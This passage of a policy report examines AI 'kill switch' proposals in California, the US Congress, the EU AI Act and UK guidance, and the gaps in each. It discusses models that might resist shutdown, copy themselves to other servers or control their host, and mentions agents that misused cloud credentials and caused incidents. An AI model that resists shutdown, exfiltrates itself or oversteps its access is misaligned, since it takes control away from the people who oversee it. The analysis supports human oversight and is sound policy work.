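The Al Bayan news article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would prepare the protocols with their cloud providers, and that these would include halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. This goes further than the federal bill because it treats the model as a possible adversary.

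The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in if the developer could not or would not. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. Unlike the Secretary of Homeland Security, they could act before an incident occurred. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

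The least restrictive measure could be a poor choice against a system that might resist. Slowing the model or closing a few accounts would warn it that people were worried, and if it controlled its host, it could use the time to prepare. Officials could reasonably judge a mild measure insufficient in such a case, but that decision would be easier to defend in court if the law mentioned this risk.

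### Who checks the checkers

California has passed two laws that a verified kill switch could rely on. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The state's order gives the responsible agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to finish key work on the register.

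Auditors who depend on the companies they audit may be reluctant to fail them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report recommends that California license auditors and withdraw the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies.

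Even an independent auditor can set a test that is too easy. Leading models usually stop when simply asked to, as in *ShutdownMod*, but that does not show whether they could tamper with the shutdown. A harder test would start with hostile software in full control of the operating system, like the exercise for management controllers.

California's legislators can start introducing bills on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on the recommendations. A bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028, or sooner if the legislature treated it as urgent.

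### The EU's stop button and Britain's advice

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that the person in charge can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button "or a similar procedure". A general chatbot or programming agent is not high-risk by default, so the article does not cover many of the systems in the American debate.

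The requirement for a safe state is useful because a system that controls a water pump or traffic lights should not simply shut off. The EU therefore asks for a plan for what the equipment should do after the AI stops, which the American proposals mostly leave to the company.

The article was written for a fairly cooperative machine. It helps a supervisor who has noticed a bad decision, but sets no standard for a system that interferes with the stop button. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit their flaws, but it does not require the button to be protected from the system itself. For most of the listed uses, the maker also carries out the assessment itself before putting the product on the market.

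The Act became law in 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most of the listed uses.

A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill deals with shutdown. In guidance from August 2026, the country's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may need to cut an AI agent's network access and its links to the infrastructure running the model, because stopping the agent's process may not be enough.

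This advice suits agents whose program and model run on different machines. But it is not legally required, and it works against a hijacked machine only if the cut is made somewhere that machine can't control.

### The missing requirement

The AI Kill Switch Act, California's executive order and Article 14 do not require a shutdown mechanism that works after the operating system has been taken over. None of them mentions a management controller, an independent power switch or an off-switch in a chip. The closest provisions are the action recommended in the British guidance and the test in California's recommendations.

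There are good reasons not to name particular hardware in a law. Chip off-switches do not yet exist in silicon, and today's management controllers have known flaws. A legislature could instead require that the company be able to stop the system within a fixed time while hostile software has administrator control of every machine the system runs on. The company could meet that requirement with switched power outlets, a management network or a guarded network card, and an auditor could test whether it had.

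Such a clause would also have to require separate credentials for the power controls, because an intruder might already hold some of the company's cloud credentials, as the agents at OpenAI did.

### Why lawmakers want a mandate

The main argument for a legal duty is that companies have little incentive to prepare for a shutdown or order one, because much of the harm from failing to respond to an emergency may fall on others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called for governments to have tools to intervene. According to Arab48, he compared the industry to a car with an accelerator but no brake.

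Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company the bill would cover, the maximum fine for each day of delay equals about 15 days of revenue from its AI system, though a very large company might find the fine easier to pay.

If courts hold companies liable for their agents' cyberattacks, the companies will have a stronger reason to stop a suspicious agent early, even without a kill-switch law. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on these grounds the week the recommendations came out, CalMatters reported. But such lawsuits would not specify what kind of switch to build, and courts rule only after the damage is done.

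Paul objected in the Senate that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad duties. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the committee because another study could cause more delay.

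The House bill's thresholds partly address this objection, because they would exclude a small medical company. The bill might cover a large one, since it also applies to companies that build someone else's model into their own products. A small company outside the law would still lose its service if its supplier's model were shut down.

### Abuse and false orders

A government could use a shutdown power against a company it disliked. The AI Kill Switch Act has some protections against this. The Secretary must consult two other officials, choose a proportionate measure and report to Congress. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

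But requesting reconsideration does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and if the Secretary does not, the request is refused. A company that used its full 48 hours could spend a week under a mistaken order before the department's review ended. The definition of losing control is also broad, with no minimum level of harm, so an AI system that pursues any unintended goal might meet it. California's plan would also put the order into effect before court review, although a developer could ask for a temporary injunction.

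Suspending every order during an appeal would protect companies better but would make the orders useless in a real emergency. As a compromise, an order could take effect at once and expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it.

Criminals and hostile states could also try to misuse the mechanism, which is NVIDIA's objection to off-switches in chips. Because the federal bill gives the government no direct connection to the servers, someone who broke into a government computer could not use it to switch off a model. An attacker could still send the company a forged order, and the bill does not specify how the company should verify an order. A signed order and a call to a known number would reduce that risk, but both would need a backup in case the emergency had disrupted communications.

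### Outages

Many businesses now depend on a few large AI models, so even a justified shutdown could cause widespread disruption. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised this concern soon after the bill appeared.

The bill provides for a graduated response, in which the department must consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, as well as the risk to critical infrastructure. These measures suit a model that is giving dangerous answers but is still under its owner's control. If an intruder has taken over the servers, an earlier version running on the same machines is no safer, so the backup needs separate machines and credentials. Customers that provide essential services would also need their own fallback, as the hospital in Almere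 had.

### Models that other people run

A mandate on developers cannot stop a model that someone else has downloaded. The federal bill would require people running a copy to be able to shut it down only if their business met the $500 million threshold. Al Bayan reports that California's advisers acknowledge that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. An American order would also have little force against an operator abroad.

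Supporters of a mandate can reply that the most capable models usually run in large data centres, where their owners are easy to identify. A law that covered only these data centres would still reach the companies whose agents caused the incidents of July 2026. This argument weakens as downloadable models catch up, and it fails once a model has copied itself elsewhere.

AI companies often rent their servers from cloud companies, which control the management controllers, the power and the outer network. These controls are the most likely to keep working after an operating system is taken over, but the federal bill places its duties on the company that offers the AI system, which may be unable to use them. California's recommendation that developers plan shutdowns with their cloud providers would address this if the plan named someone at the cloud company who could cut the power at any hour.
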